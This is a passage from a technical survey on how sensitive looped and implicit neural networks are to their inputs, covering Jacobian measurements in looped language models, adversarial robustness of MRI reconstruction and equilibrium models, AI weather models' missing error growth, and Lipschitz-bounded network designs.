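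An average factor can hide uneven growth. A factor of 1.060 at each of 28 layers would multiply a disturbance by about 5, but Ha and colleagues report that disturbances in Qwen3-1.7B grew more than 80-fold.

Random noise can't establish that Huginn's update is a contraction, as Ha and colleagues call it, because Huginn's state has 5,280 numbers per token and random noise will almost always miss a few expanding directions. Lu and colleagues looked for such directions by estimating the largest eigenvalues of the update's Jacobian while Huginn worked through mathematics problems. At three iterations near the middle of the loop, they found an expanding direction in nine of 64 solutions, with eigenvalues of up to about 1.25. In some other solutions, an eigenvalue was slightly below −1, so a disturbance in that direction would change sign at each iteration and grow slowly.

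Late in the loop, the largest eigenvalue had a magnitude below 1 in 10 of 12 measurements. An update that expands some directions midway through the loop can still converge if later iterations shrink them again. Huginn's update therefore seems to shrink most disturbances most of the time, but no single contraction factor holds for every state and prompt.

A shortcut that uses only the weights gives a very different number. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* reports a spectral radius of 0.24 for the part of Huginn's update that would carry the old state forward linearly. Taken at face value, this would multiply a disturbance by about 0.24 at each iteration, while Ha and colleagues measured 0.892. According to the paper, the linear analysis doesn't apply to Huginn because the model rescales its state inside the loop. The calculation also leaves out how the attention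 and feedforward layers respond.

Olszowiec and colleagues added much larger noise and looked at its effect on the final answers. The Ouro models, which have no injection, still answered properly when the noise was as large as the state. At twice that size they misread requests, and at four times they produced broken or unrelated text. The models with injection were largely unaffected by noise 50 times as large as the state.

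This large difference doesn't establish an advantage in robustness, because the test added noise to the two kinds of model at different places. In Ouro, it added noise to the embedded prompt, the only copy of the input that the loop receives. In the models with injection, it added noise to the random starting state, and the loop then received a clean copy of the prompt at every iteration. The test therefore measured Ouro's sensitivity to its input, but the other models' sensitivity to their starting state. A fair comparison would also add noise to the injected prompt.

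Averaging Jacobians can make a network look less sensitive than it is. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) calculated how a change in an early state of Ouro affects later states and averaged the resulting matrices over 1,000 texts. Over short distances, the matrices for different texts agreed, and their size was about 1.3 to 1.5, on a scale where a matrix that changes nothing has size 1. Across more than one loop, the average matrix's size was only 0.13 to 0.3.

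The drop occurs because the direction of the response depends on the text. If a small change moves an output by +10 in one text and by −10 in another, the average response is zero, although the output is very sensitive in both. Wang and Reid used the average matrix to find directions that have the same meaning across texts. Estimating the Lipschitz constant requires computing the norm of each matrix first and then taking the maximum of those norms.

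Wang and Reid also found that Huginn keeps information across iterations by recomputing it from the injected prompt, and that direct edits to the state had an effect only within about two iterations. The toy update $y/2 + x$ similarly halves any change to the state $y$ at each iteration but adds the input $x$ again in full.

None of these measurements gives $L_t$ for small changes to a prompt. Huginn would be a convenient model for measuring it. One could keep the random start fixed, add a small perturbation to the embedded prompt at every iteration, and record how the next-token scores change after each loop. An optimiser could then search for the perturbation that changes the scores most. The result would be a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of the $t$-step map from the embedded prompt to the scores, unaffected by answer length or word-by-word generation.

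## Telling necessary sensitivity from a fault

A rising $L_t$ can mean that a network is getting closer to a steep target map, or that it has a fault. Liu and colleagues interpret their own experiments the first way, arguing that the sensitivity of the fixed point is a property of the target map, so any accurate model, iterative or not, must share it. Part of this claim is easy to prove. But an accurate model can still be much more sensitive than its target, and a steep map magnifies noise and attacks as much as it magnifies information.

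### What accuracy does and doesn't imply

Suppose a model $f$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the target map $F$ at two inputs, $x$ and $x'$. The model's two outputs then differ by at least the difference between the target's outputs minus $2\varepsilon$, so

$$\frac{\|f(x) - f(x')\|}{\|x - x'\|} \ge \frac{\|F(x) - F(x')\| - 2\varepsilon}{\|x - x'\|}$$

If the inputs are 0.1 apart and the correct outputs are 0.5 apart, the target's ratio is 5. A model with errors of at most 0.05 must produce outputs at least 0.4 apart, so its ratio must be at least 4. This argument works only when the model's errors are small compared with the difference between the correct outputs. In the linear-programming experiment, the errors were too large to imply any particular ratio.

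An accurate model can still be arbitrarily sensitive. Suppose the target is $5x$ and the model is $5x + 0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$. The model is never wrong by more than 0.001, but its slope ranges from −5 to 15, so its Lipschitz constant is 15, three times the target's.

Liu and colleagues also argue that a model with a large constant can still perform well on new examples. When they widened an ordinary graph network for linear programs from 8 to 32 features per node, its training error fell from 0.233 to 0.112 but its test error rose from 0.273 to 0.318. The implicit version's test error kept falling up to 16 features and rose only slightly at 32, which they attribute to the simplicity of the repeated update. The test problems were of the same kind as the training problems, so the result is little evidence about noisy or hostile inputs. Liu and colleagues accept that limiting the fixed point's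 Lipschitz constant improves robustness to such inputs, but they object that it restricts which maps a model can represent.

### Signal and noise get the same gain

Deblurring shows the difficulty in its simplest form. Take one wave pattern in a photograph, and suppose the blur shrinks it to 0.2 of its strength. Let $x$ be its strength in the blurred photograph and $y$ the current estimate of its original strength. The following update undoes the blur gradually:

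$$y \leftarrow y + 0.2\,(x - 0.2y)$$

The bracket is the difference between the observed strength and the strength that the current estimate would have after blurring. Starting from zero, the estimate after $t$ updates is

$$y_t = 5\,(1 - 0.96^t)\,x$$

The gain, the factor that multiplies $x$, is 0.2 after one update, 1.7 after ten, 4.4 after 50 and 5 in the limit. Undoing the blur completely requires a gain of 5, so a model that does it must become this sensitive.

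Suppose the wave's original strength is 1, so its blurred strength is 0.2, and the camera adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The update can't separate the blurred wave from the noise, so it multiplies both by the same gain.

| Updates | Gain | Detail restored | Noise in the output | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 4% | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 34% | 0.34 | 0.55 |
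| 17 | 2.5 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 4.4 | 87% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Limit | 5 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The mean squared error is the square of the missing detail plus the square of the noise. In the limit it is 1, which is no better than leaving the wave out. This is twice the error after 17 updates, even though the iteration has worked as intended.

Stopping early therefore reduces noise but loses detail, and the best time to stop depends on how much noise there is. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 instead of 0.2, the error is lowest after about 113 updates, and continuing to the limit raises it only from 0.0099 to 0.0100.

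In a whole photograph, stopping early mostly limits the restoration of the waves that the blur weakened most. If the update uses each wave's own blur factor in place of 0.2, a wave that the blur shrinks to 0.9 of its original size is 99% restored after three updates. For a wave shrunk to 0.02, the gain approaches 50 as the updates continue, but it is only 0.99 after 50 updates.

The sensitivity a task requires depends on the noise in its data as well as on the target. In the example, the exact inverse of the blur has a sensitivity of 5. When the photograph has noise of 0.2, the multiplier with the lowest mean squared error is 2.5, which is half as sensitive.

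*Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) describes a similar trade-off for inverse problems in general, which involve recovering something from indirect measurements. It cites strong theoretical evidence that networks cannot be both highly accurate and stable on such problems, even when the measurements are linear. It also shows that when the noise is large, networks can give solutions that are very robust relative to that noise.

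An attacker can do more damage than random noise of the same length by putting the whole perturbation into the wave with the highest gain. Some of this vulnerability is unavoidable. A real detail of strength 1 would change the blurred wave by 0.2, so a method that restores the real detail will also produce a false one when an attacker adds the same change. The method could distinguish the two cases only by using other knowledge about the image.

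### Five checks

The checks below help to separate a steep target from a faulty model. The later ones take more work.

1. Has the iteration converged? The steps should shrink towards zero, and a different starting state should lead to the same answer. Otherwise $L_t$ describes an unfinished or unstable run.
2. Does $L_t$ level off? It can take longer to do so than the state, as it does for the reciprocal. If the target has no finite constant, $L_t$ may never level off over the whole domain, and this check works only on inputs kept away from the places where the target breaks down.
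3. Does $L_t$ match the target's own ratio on the same pairs? For inputs of 0.1 and 0.11, the ratio for $1/x$ is 90.9, so the reciprocal update was still slightly too flat after 100 steps, when its ratio was 88.2. It is safer to compare the output changes themselves than only their lengths, because a model can move by the right distance in the wrong direction.
4. Does the ratio stay low for changes that shouldn't matter, such as new noise in a photograph or a paraphrase of a question? The correct answer is the same for both inputs, so the target's ratio is zero. Some response may be unavoidable, as in the deblurring example, which makes it useful to run a trusted method on the same inputs.
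5. Does an optimised perturbation find a much larger ratio? On pairs 0.1 apart, the model $5x + 0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$ has a ratio between 4.98 and 5.02 and looks perfect. A search over very short perturbations finds a ratio of 15 where the target's is still 5.

Convergence alone is weak evidence that a network's answer is correct. Buehlmaier trained a looped transformer to copy a symbol, and it converged to a stable fixed point with the wrong answer. Only a comparison with the target can detect this error.

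The third check would need no new data for the three numerical experiments by Liu and colleagues, because they already had the correct answers for the altered inputs. The fourth would need a new deblurring test, because each original photograph and its altered versions contained the same noise. The measured plateau near 5 therefore doesn't show how the model responds to a change in noise alone.

### Invented and missing details in medical images

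Researchers have argued about this distinction most directly in medical imaging. An MRI scanner measures some of the frequencies in an image, and software reconstructs the image from them. Taking fewer measurements shortens the scan, but then many different images fit the data, and the software has to choose one.

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested six networks that reconstruct MRI or CT scans. They used gradient ascent to find a small change that altered the reconstruction as much as possible. In most tests they changed the image itself and then simulated the scan, so a correct reconstruction would change by the same small amount as the image.

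Antun and colleagues found that barely visible changes led to severe distortions in the images reconstructed by three MRI networks, Deep MRI, AUTOMAP and MRI-VN. The smallest change they tried on Deep MRI was invisible, yet it produced false features that a doctor would find hard to dismiss. A CT network, Med 50, was moderately unstable. They also ran the same altered data through an established method based on compressed sensing, which assumes that the image has a simple description. Its reconstructions hardly changed, so they concluded that the networks were at fault and not the reconstruction problem.

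They also tested for too little sensitivity by adding small but clearly visible details, such as playing-card symbols and a line of text. Ell 50, a CT network trained only on pictures of ellipses, erased all of them. Its ratio of output change to input change was too low for details that mattered. Deep MRI kept the details, although its training images contained nothing similar. So a network can react far too strongly to one change and correctly to another, which a single Lipschitz constant can't express.

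Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, objected that Antun and colleagues had searched for harmful input changes only for the networks. A change designed to harm one method may do nothing to another, so the classical method hadn't been tested on its own worst case. Genzel and colleagues trained more than 25 networks and attacked both the networks and total-variation minimisation, a classical method that looks for an image that fits the measurements with as little total change as possible between neighbouring pixels. They fixed the length of each perturbation relative to the measurements and kept the worst result from several random starts.

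In every task, they found networks at least as robust as the classical method. The tasks ranged from one-dimensional signals to real knee scans, where the networks reconstructed 102,400 pixels from 17,178 measurements. For both kinds of method, an optimised perturbation did much more damage than random noise of the same size.

Genzel and colleagues tested networks on simulated MRI scans of ellipses. The networks' errors were almost invisible for perturbations of up to 3% of the measurements' length, but at the highest level tested, the networks drew ellipses that weren't in the original image. When the same perturbed measurements were given to total-variation minimisation, the same ellipses appeared. The attack had put evidence of ellipses into the data, so any method that relies on the data has to be sensitive to it.

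They also found that training without noise can cause avoidable instability. One of their designs, ItNet, alternates between a network and a step that pulls the image towards the measurements, like the deblurring update. When they trained it on noiseless measurements of handwritten digits, its error rose sharply at about 15% adversarial noise. Adding random noise during training prevented this. The deblurring example suggests that this is because the training loss without noise is lowest when the gain is as close to 5 as possible, whereas noise in the training data makes a lower gain more accurate.

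Genzel and colleagues suggest that a lack of noise in training might also explain the failures that Antun and colleagues found. That can't be the whole explanation, because AUTOMAP was among the networks that failed, and Antun and colleagues list it as trained with white noise added to its measurements.

The two studies don't contradict each other. Genzel and colleagues tested relatives of some of the six networks, not the networks themselves, and they explicitly don't claim that every learned method is stable. Their networks show that similar tasks can be solved without such extreme sensitivity, so most of what Antun and colleagues measured was probably a fault. This conclusion depends on the strength of the attacks. The attack on total variation ran fewer solver iterations as a shortcut, which may have weakened it, but that would have favoured the classical method over the networks.

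### Attacks on implicit models

When an implicit model's fixed point attracts nearby states, the iteration corrects small disturbances to the state. This led people to expect these models to resist attacks, but an attacker changes the input, which moves the fixed point itself. Yang, Pang and Liu (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, note that ordinary models of this kind turned out to be vulnerable. *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* (2024) adds that researchers therefore often combine them with other defences, such as adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked examples. These defences can reduce accuracy on clean images, which fell from 78% to 55% in a very small model that Yang and colleagues cite.

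Implicit models are also harder to test than ordinary networks. A gradient-based attack needs the gradient of the output the model computes. Software often uses the formula for the fixed point's sensitivity, $(I - J_y)^{-1}J_x$, which is correct only if the solver has reached the fixed point. If the solver stopped earlier, the attack follows the gradient of a different function.

The deblurring update shows how much this can matter. Take two waves that the blur shrinks to 0.2 and 0.02, and stop after 50 updates:

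| Wave's blur factor | Gain at the fixed point | Actual gain after 50 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 4.4 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 0.99 |

An attacker who uses the fixed-point formula puts the whole perturbation into the second wave, where the calculated gain is 50, but the output moves by only 0.99 times the perturbation's length. Putting it into the first wave would have moved the output by 4.4 times that length. The attack therefore makes the model look more than four times as robust as it is.

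Yang and colleagues found signs of this problem in equilibrium models they had adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. For some of these models, the solver needed more steps to reach a fixed point, or could no longer find one in its usual number of steps. When they ran a standard ten-step attack aimed at the final state, the solver's earlier states were always more robust to it than the final state.

This may be because the earlier states really were less sensitive, as the deblurring estimate is after ten updates, or the attack may have failed because it used the gradient for the wrong state. To find out, Yang and colleagues built attacks that use gradients for the earlier states. One method updates an estimate of the gradient alongside the state at every solver step. The other runs a few extra updates from an intermediate state and backpropagates through them. An attack can then use the gradient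 for one early state or the average over all of them.

They also used the earlier states as a defence, by stopping the solver early or averaging its states. They chose the stopping point by running the standard attack on a development set and picking the state that withstood it best. That could be the state where the attack works worst rather than the one where the model is most robust, so a fair test has to use the new attacks as well. With those included, the adversarially trained equilibrium models were about as robust as ordinary networks of similar size, or more so. The new gradients are still estimates, so a better attack might lower the measured robustness.

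Guaranteed bounds avoid the problem because they don't depend on an attack succeeding. *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification* (Chen, Magron and colleagues, 2021) uses semidefinite programming to compute such bounds for small equilibrium models built to have exactly one fixed point. Its experiments cover only simple models for handwritten digits.

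### When more iterations make the answer worse

Some looped networks, including some of the looped transformers trained on shuffles, become less accurate if they run for too long. Bansal and colleagues called this overthinking in 2022. They reduced it with input injection and with training that discouraged behaviour tied to a particular iteration number. In the same year, Anil and colleagues found that equilibrium models do better on harder problems if they reach the same result from different starting states. Comparing a model's results from two starting states is therefore a quick test to make before giving it more iterations.

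$L_t$ alone isn't enough to diagnose such a decline. In the deblurring example, $L_t$ rises while the answer gets worse, because the update is amplifying noise. In a loop without input injection, $L_t$ can fall towards zero while the answer gets worse, because the loop is losing information about its input. $L_t$ can also level off normally while the loop converges to a wrong fixed point.

Repeating the run with cleaner inputs helps separate these cases. Without noise, the error of the deblurring update falls at every step. If a network's error still rises on clean inputs, the learned update is at fault, and stopping early only hides the problem.

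### Weather models that react too little

Too little error growth can also be a fault. AI weather models learn to predict the atmosphere a few hours ahead and then apply that step repeatedly. The starting state is their only input, so the relevant sensitivity is how fast an error in that state grows.

In the real atmosphere, very small errors grow fast. They start in storm clouds, reach their full size there within hours, and then spread to larger and larger weather systems. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect, and they believe it limits forecasts to about two weeks, however good the observations are. The ratio of the final error to the initial error grows without limit as the initial error shrinks. If the ratio had a ceiling, a small enough initial error would allow a forecast of any length.

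Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested the AI model Pangu-Weather against ICON, a conventional model that solves the equations of atmospheric physics. They started several runs from states that differed by 0.1% of the uncertainty in current observations, then measured how much the winds varied between runs.

After three days, the variance of Pangu's winds had grown by a factor of only 3.1, so the typical wind difference, which scales with the square root of variance, had grown by a factor of about 1.8. Pangu's variance was five orders of magnitude below ICON's, so its wind differences were about 300 times too small. When the initial differences were as large as today's real uncertainty, the two models roughly agreed, with Pangu's variance only 1.9 times lower. A test that used only realistic perturbations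 would therefore have missed most of the fault.

The fault matters when estimating how far ahead forecasts could reach. If errors always doubled once a day, making the initial error 1,000 times smaller would extend the forecast by ten days, and doing so again would add another ten. Pangu's nearly constant error growth rate implies that forecasts could be extended this way without limit.

*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) reports a larger test, comparing six AI models with ICON. In ICON, the variance grew by about five orders of magnitude in the first 12 hours. Pangu and Aurora showed no such rapid growth. The other four models did grow small errors faster at first when they ran on graphics processors, but this turned out to be numerical noise. Their early errors were spread fairly evenly over the map, whereas ICON's appeared where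 it was raining. Two of the four, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, lost their fast growth completely on an ordinary processor. A growth rate that looks right can therefore come from rounding, which is a reason to check where the growth occurs and repeat the run on different hardware.

Some newer models generate a range of possible forecasts from one starting state. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) tested four of them and found that errors moved from small to large scales, as they should. The test provides less evidence about tiny errors. In three of the models, the forecasts already differed at scales of around 400 kilometres by as much as they ever would, so there was no early growth left to observe. The fourth, a version of NeuralGCM, started with less than a tenth of the expected variance at that scale and never reached the expected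 level.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the missing growth to the training data, which leave out small and fast processes. They tested this on a standard toy model of the atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, training 12 networks with the same architecture and loss on data that varied in completeness. Networks trained on every variable at the finest time steps reproduced the rapid growth of small errors. Networks trained on only the slow variables at coarse time steps did not, and errors in their slow variables grew at about an eighth of the true rate. But these networks forecast the slow variables about seven times more accurately.

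Pangu shows a similar trade-off. It consists of four networks, with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours, and forecasters normally use the longest steps they can. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each network on its own. The 24-hour network gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and the 1-hour network for 2.0 days. Small errors grew much faster in the 1-hour network, almost as they do in ICON.

This doesn't mean that the 1-hour network has learned the true butterfly effect, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim it has. At the smallest scales, the differences between its runs grew larger than is physically possible. It also must run 216 times to make a nine-day forecast, while the 24-hour network runs nine times, so its errors have more chances to build up. The number of steps probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because shortening the time step in the toy model did not bring back the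 rapid growth when the fast variables were missing.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that the missing sensitivity is an advantage for forecasting large weather systems but a fault for representing the atmosphere's physics. The deblurring example is similar, since a gain of 2.5 gives a better estimate from noisy data than the true inverse's gain of 5. Pangu's low sensitivity currently does little harm to everyday forecasts. Selz and Craig (2023) estimate that the fast growth of small errors would begin to dominate if better observations cut the initial uncertainty to 10–20% of its current level. Someone who used Pangu to decide whether to pay for such observations would overestimate their benefit.

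## Limiting the sensitivity of iterated networks, and what it costs

People limit the sensitivity of iterated networks for two purposes. Some want the iteration to converge, which they can guarantee by bounding how strongly each update responds to the current state. Others want the output to withstand disturbances, which requires bounding how strongly the final output responds to the input. A network can converge quickly and still be extremely sensitive to its input.

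### Convergence without robustness

The update $y/2 + 100x$ halves the distance between any two states, so a state that starts at zero is within 1% of the fixed point after seven steps. The fixed point is $200x$, so a change of 0.01 in the input moves the output by 2.

Limiting the finished map's sensitivity also requires limiting each update's sensitivity to the input, $L_x$, because the bound for the finished map, $L_x/(1-\mu)$, is proportional to $L_x$. A final output layer multiplies this bound by the layer's norm.

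Some designs guarantee convergence without such a limit. Gabor, Piotrowski and Cavalcante (2024), in *Positive Concave Deep Equilibrium Models*, allow only nonnegative weights and activation functions that rise less steeply as their input grows, such as tanh for positive inputs. They prove that the network then has exactly one fixed point for each allowed input, and that plain iteration converges to it geometrically.

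With one unit and a weight of 1, the update is $z \leftarrow \tanh(z + x)$ for $x > 0$. The curve starts above the diagonal and flattens as $z$ grows, so it crosses the diagonal once, and the iteration converges to that fixed point for every positive $x$. But the fixed point's sensitivity to $x$ grows without limit as $x$ approaches 0. It is about 47 at $x = 0.001$ and about 4,800 at $x = 10^{-6}$.

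A fixed point can also be insensitive to the input when plain iteration doesn't converge to it. The update $-2z + 0.3x$ has the fixed point $0.1x$, which changes only a tenth as much as $x$, but each step of plain iteration doubles the distance from it. A network like this is usable if a better solver finds the fixed point.

### Monotone implicit models

Monotone implicit models, which Winston and Kolter introduced in 2020, allow updates of this kind and still bound the finished map. The state solves

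$$z = \sigma(Wz + Ux + b)$$

where $\sigma$ is an activation function such as ReLU. Kolter, in *Deep neural networks via monotone operators*, gives the condition on $W$ as

$$W + W^\top \preceq 2(1-m)\,I, \qquad m > 0$$

This means that $v \cdot Wv \le (1-m)\|v\|^2$ for every vector $v$, where $m$ is the strength of the monotonicity. For a single unit, the condition is $W \le 1 - m$, so $W$ has no lower bound. A contraction would need $W$ to be between −1 and 1.

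Under this condition there is exactly one fixed point for every input, and its Lipschitz constant is at most $\|U\|_2/m$. The size of $W$ doesn't appear in the bound. For ReLU, the proof takes only a few lines. Let the input change by $\Delta x$ and the fixed point by $\Delta z$, so that the input to the ReLUs changes by $\Delta v = W\Delta z + U\Delta x$. A ReLU's output changes in the same direction as its input and by no more, so $\Delta z \cdot (\Delta v - \Delta z) \ge 0$. Therefore

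$$\|\Delta z\|^2 \le \Delta z \cdot W\Delta z + \Delta z \cdot U\Delta x \le (1-m)\|\Delta z\|^2 + \|U\|_2\,\|\Delta x\|\,\|\Delta z\|$$

Subtracting $(1-m)\|\Delta z\|^2$ from both sides and dividing by $m\|\Delta z\|$ gives the bound.

For a numerical case, take two ReLU units with $U = I$, $b = 0$ and

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -3 \\ 3 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The off-diagonal entries cancel in $W + W^\top$, which leaves the identity matrix, so $m = 0.5$ and the Lipschitz constant is at most $1/0.5 = 2$. At the input $(1, -10)$, the fixed point is $(2, 0)$. The second unit is off, so the first unit's equation is $z_1 = 0.5z_1 + x_1$, which gives $z_1 = 2x_1$. The sensitivity there is exactly 2, so no tighter bound is possible for this network.

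At the input $(1, 0)$, both units are on and the sensitivity is only 0.33. Plain iteration fails there because $W$ stretches every vector by a factor of 3.04. Moving only 5% of the way at each step multiplies the remaining distance by about 0.986, so the iteration converges slowly near that point. Kolter uses faster solvers that are guaranteed to converge for these models.

In *Estimating Lipschitz Constants of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models*, Pabbaraju, Winston and Kolter (2021) derive bounds of this kind on how much the output responds to changes in the input and in the weights. They describe the bounds as simple, tight, and small compared with those for similar standard networks. Unlike the product of layer norms, the bounds don't get looser with depth, which matters because these models are in effect infinitely deep.

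The condition restricts what the model can learn. According to Kolter, randomly initialised weights usually satisfy it, but training soon breaks it. The remedy is to train unrestricted matrices $F$ and $G$ and set

$$W = (1-m)I - F^\top F + G^\top - G$$

The term $-F^\top F$ can only lower $v \cdot Wv$, and $G^\top - G$ contributes zero, so the condition always holds. On CIFAR-10, a monotone model with 170,000 parameters reached 74.1% accuracy, while the best competing implicit model of that size with a guaranteed solution reached 60.6%. A monotone model with a million parameters reached 89.7%. Kolter nevertheless says that monotone models perform worse in practice than ordinary implicit models.

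### Building a chosen bound into the weights

A monotone model's bound still depends on $U$, which can grow in training. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks*, let the designer choose a bound $\gamma$ for the whole map from input to output. They then calculate $W$ from the other weights so that the bound always holds.

The idea is easiest to see with one ReLU unit, where $u$ is the input weight and $w$ the output weight. In the simplest case their formula keeps the feedback weight below

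$$W = 1 - \frac{u^2 + w^2}{2\gamma}$$

When the unit is on, the slope of the whole map is $uw/(1-W)$. When $W$ is at its upper limit, this slope equals $2\gamma uw/(u^2+w^2)$, which never exceeds $\gamma$ because $2uw \le u^2 + w^2$. With $u = w = 2$, $W$ has to be below 0.2 if $\gamma = 5$, and below −3 if $\gamma = 1$. The network can have strong connections to the input and output, but it has to offset them with negative feedback.

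Revay and colleagues also let the units have different weights in the condition on $W$, which admits more networks. The matrix with rows $(0.5, 10)$ and $(0, 0.5)$, whose powers grow before they shrink, fails the monotone condition because it would need $m = -4.5$, but it passes the weighted one. Its fixed point can move about 40 times as far as the input does, so with $U$ and the output matrix equal to the identity, any $\gamma$ below 40 would rule it out.

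They trained fully connected models on handwritten digits and attacked them with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 5 and 10. The errors are percentages.

| Model | Largest ratio found | Clean error | Error, attack up to 5 | Error, attack up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained implicit | 239 | 2.08 | 48.8 | 77.9 |
| Monotone | 7.75 | 2.04 | 55.8 | 88.6 |
| Bound of 5 | 2.91 | 1.81 | 46.4 | 95.4 |
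| Bound of 1 | 0.865 | 2.36 | 19.4 | 85.5 |
| Bound of 0.4 | 0.372 | 4.44 | 16.1 | 65.0 |
| Bound of 0.2 | 0.184 | 7.41 | 14.4 | 42.6 |

For bounds of 1 and below, the largest ratio found was 87% to 93% of the bound, so the bound can't be far above the true Lipschitz constant. The mildest limit gave the lowest error on clean inputs, probably because it discouraged overfitting.

The unconstrained model made fewer errors under attack than the monotone model, even though its largest ratio was 31 times as large. Its margins may have been larger, or the attack may have missed perturbations that would have caused errors. The attack takes a single step along the gradient, which works poorly on functions whose slope changes quickly. A stronger attack would probably raise all the error rates and might change how the models rank, but the proven bounds would still hold.

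The bound added almost no computation. An epoch took 14.8 seconds with a bound of 5 and 16.1 seconds without a bound. An earlier method by Pauli and colleagues, which solves a semidefinite program during training, took almost 50 times as long as unconstrained training.

On photographs of house numbers, a convolutional model with a Lipschitz bound of 2 had an error of 22.75% on unaltered images, compared with 19.5% for a monotone model. Under adversarial perturbations of length up to 10, its error was 56%, compared with 72% for the monotone model. The largest ratio of output change to input change found for the bounded model was 0.8, so the bound may be up to 2.5 times too high. Revay and colleagues suggest that the bound was looser because they used a more restrictive version of their condition.

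Havens, Araujo and colleagues show that this family includes, as special cases, monotone models and several feed-forward designs with a Lipschitz constant of 1, such as AOL. Designers can therefore transfer methods for bounding sensitivity between feed-forward and iterated networks.

### Bounds in the maximum norm

A Euclidean bound suits perturbations of limited Euclidean length, but an attacker may be able to change every pixel slightly. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can change by 0.01, the Euclidean length of the change can reach 0.55.

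Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions*, therefore work in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Their model has the state $z = \sigma(Az + Bx)$ and the output $Cz + Dx$. In place of the sum of absolute values in each row of $A$, they use

$$\nu(A) = \max_i \Big(a_{ii} + \sum_{j \ne i} |a_{ij}|\Big)$$

and require it to be below 1. The diagonal entries keep their signs, so negative feedback helps. For the matrix with rows $(-2, 1.5)$ and $(1, -1)$, the absolute row sums are 3.5 and 2, which fails the older test from *Implicit Deep Learning*. But $\nu(A)$ is the larger of −0.5 and 0, so the fixed point exists and is unique. An iteration that moves a third of the way at each step is guaranteed to find it.

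The Lipschitz constant of the whole map is at most

$$\frac{\|B\|_\infty\,\|C\|_\infty}{1 - \max(0, \nu(A))} + \|D\|_\infty$$

The formula replaces a negative $\nu(A)$ with zero because negative feedback does not help when a ReLU is off. In the example, if $B$ and $C$ have norm 1 and $D$ is zero, the Lipschitz constant is at most 1. With a constant of 10 and a margin of 2, changing each pixel by less than 0.1 cannot alter the prediction.

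The model averaged 97.72% accuracy on handwritten digits over five runs, compared with 97.62% for a monotone model of the same size and 97.21% for a model that satisfied the older row-sum test. Adding a small penalty on the Lipschitz bound reduced that bound about a hundredfold. As Jafarpour and colleagues raised the penalty, the model became more robust to an attack that shifts every pixel towards its inverted brightness. This is a mild test because the attack follows a fixed rule and doesn't search for the worst perturbation.

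They ran a stronger test on CIFAR-10 using projected gradient descent, and their models resisted it better than a monotone model, with or without the penalty. Their certificates were also better, but that comparison is less fair because they converted the monotone model's Euclidean bound to the $\ell_\infty$ norm by multiplying it by $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55. This can make the bound far looser than one derived directly in that norm.

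### Contraction for speed

In *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models*, Sato and Iiduka (2026) limit the state response to make implicit models faster. They start with an image classifier that keeps states at several resolutions and often reaches its maximum number of iterations without converging.

One way to limit a network's sensitivity is to bound the norms of its convolutions, reduce the slope of its ReLUs, replace skip connections $x + g(x)$ with weighted averages of $x$ and $g(x)$, and normalise only by subtracting the mean. Dividing by the standard deviation as well can magnify changes by a factor of up to 316 with typical settings.

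The table compares models with 10 million parameters on CIFAR-10. Each bound is on the update's response to the state.

| State bound | Speed-up | Accuracy (%) | Average test iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.00 | 93.23 | 18.0 |
| 14.43 | 1.28 | 93.73 | 15.5 |
| 1.0 | 3.33 | 91.44 | 4.8 |
| 0.03 | 4.75 | 90.47 | 2.0 |

The fastest model loses 2.76 percentage points of accuracy, so it makes about 41% more errors. Its bound is 0.03, so the incoming state hardly affects the result of an update, and the model is close to an ordinary network that runs in one or two passes. Convergence is guaranteed when the bound is below 1, but the most accurate model has a bound of 14.43.

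Most of the speed-up doesn't depend on the guarantee. When Sato and Iiduka removed the limit on the convolutions from the model with a bound of 1.0, its speed-up rose from 3.33 to 3.42 and its accuracy from 91.44% to 91.94%. When they restored the standard normalisation, the model became slightly slower than the original.

The calculation leaves out the input's path because that path doesn't affect contraction. The bounds in the table therefore give no limit on how strongly the classifier responds to a change in the image.

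### Recurrent networks that learn algorithms

A small contraction factor is unsuitable for problems that need many steps. When a network solves a maze, each convolution covers only a small neighbourhood, so information about the exit has to travel through the state over many iterations. In *Rethinking Deep Thinking*, Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2024) therefore aim for a contraction factor just below 1 for the state. They don't limit the connection from the input, because the input stays fixed during a run.

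They compared their design with an earlier recurrent network that has input injection but no limit on sensitivity. They trained 30 copies of each to compute prefix sums on 32-bit strings and tested them on 512-bit strings. Of the unconstrained networks, 2 got more than 90% of the strings completely right, compared with 28 of the constrained ones. Most of the unconstrained layers had norms above 1, so the networks' states could grow until the computation overflowed.

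The benefit varied by task. On chess puzzles, the two designs did about equally well. The constrained networks could find routes for the travelling salesperson problem, but on symmetric problems with 15 cities those routes averaged 3.99 in length, compared with 2.85 for always going to the nearest unvisited city and 7.5 for random routes.

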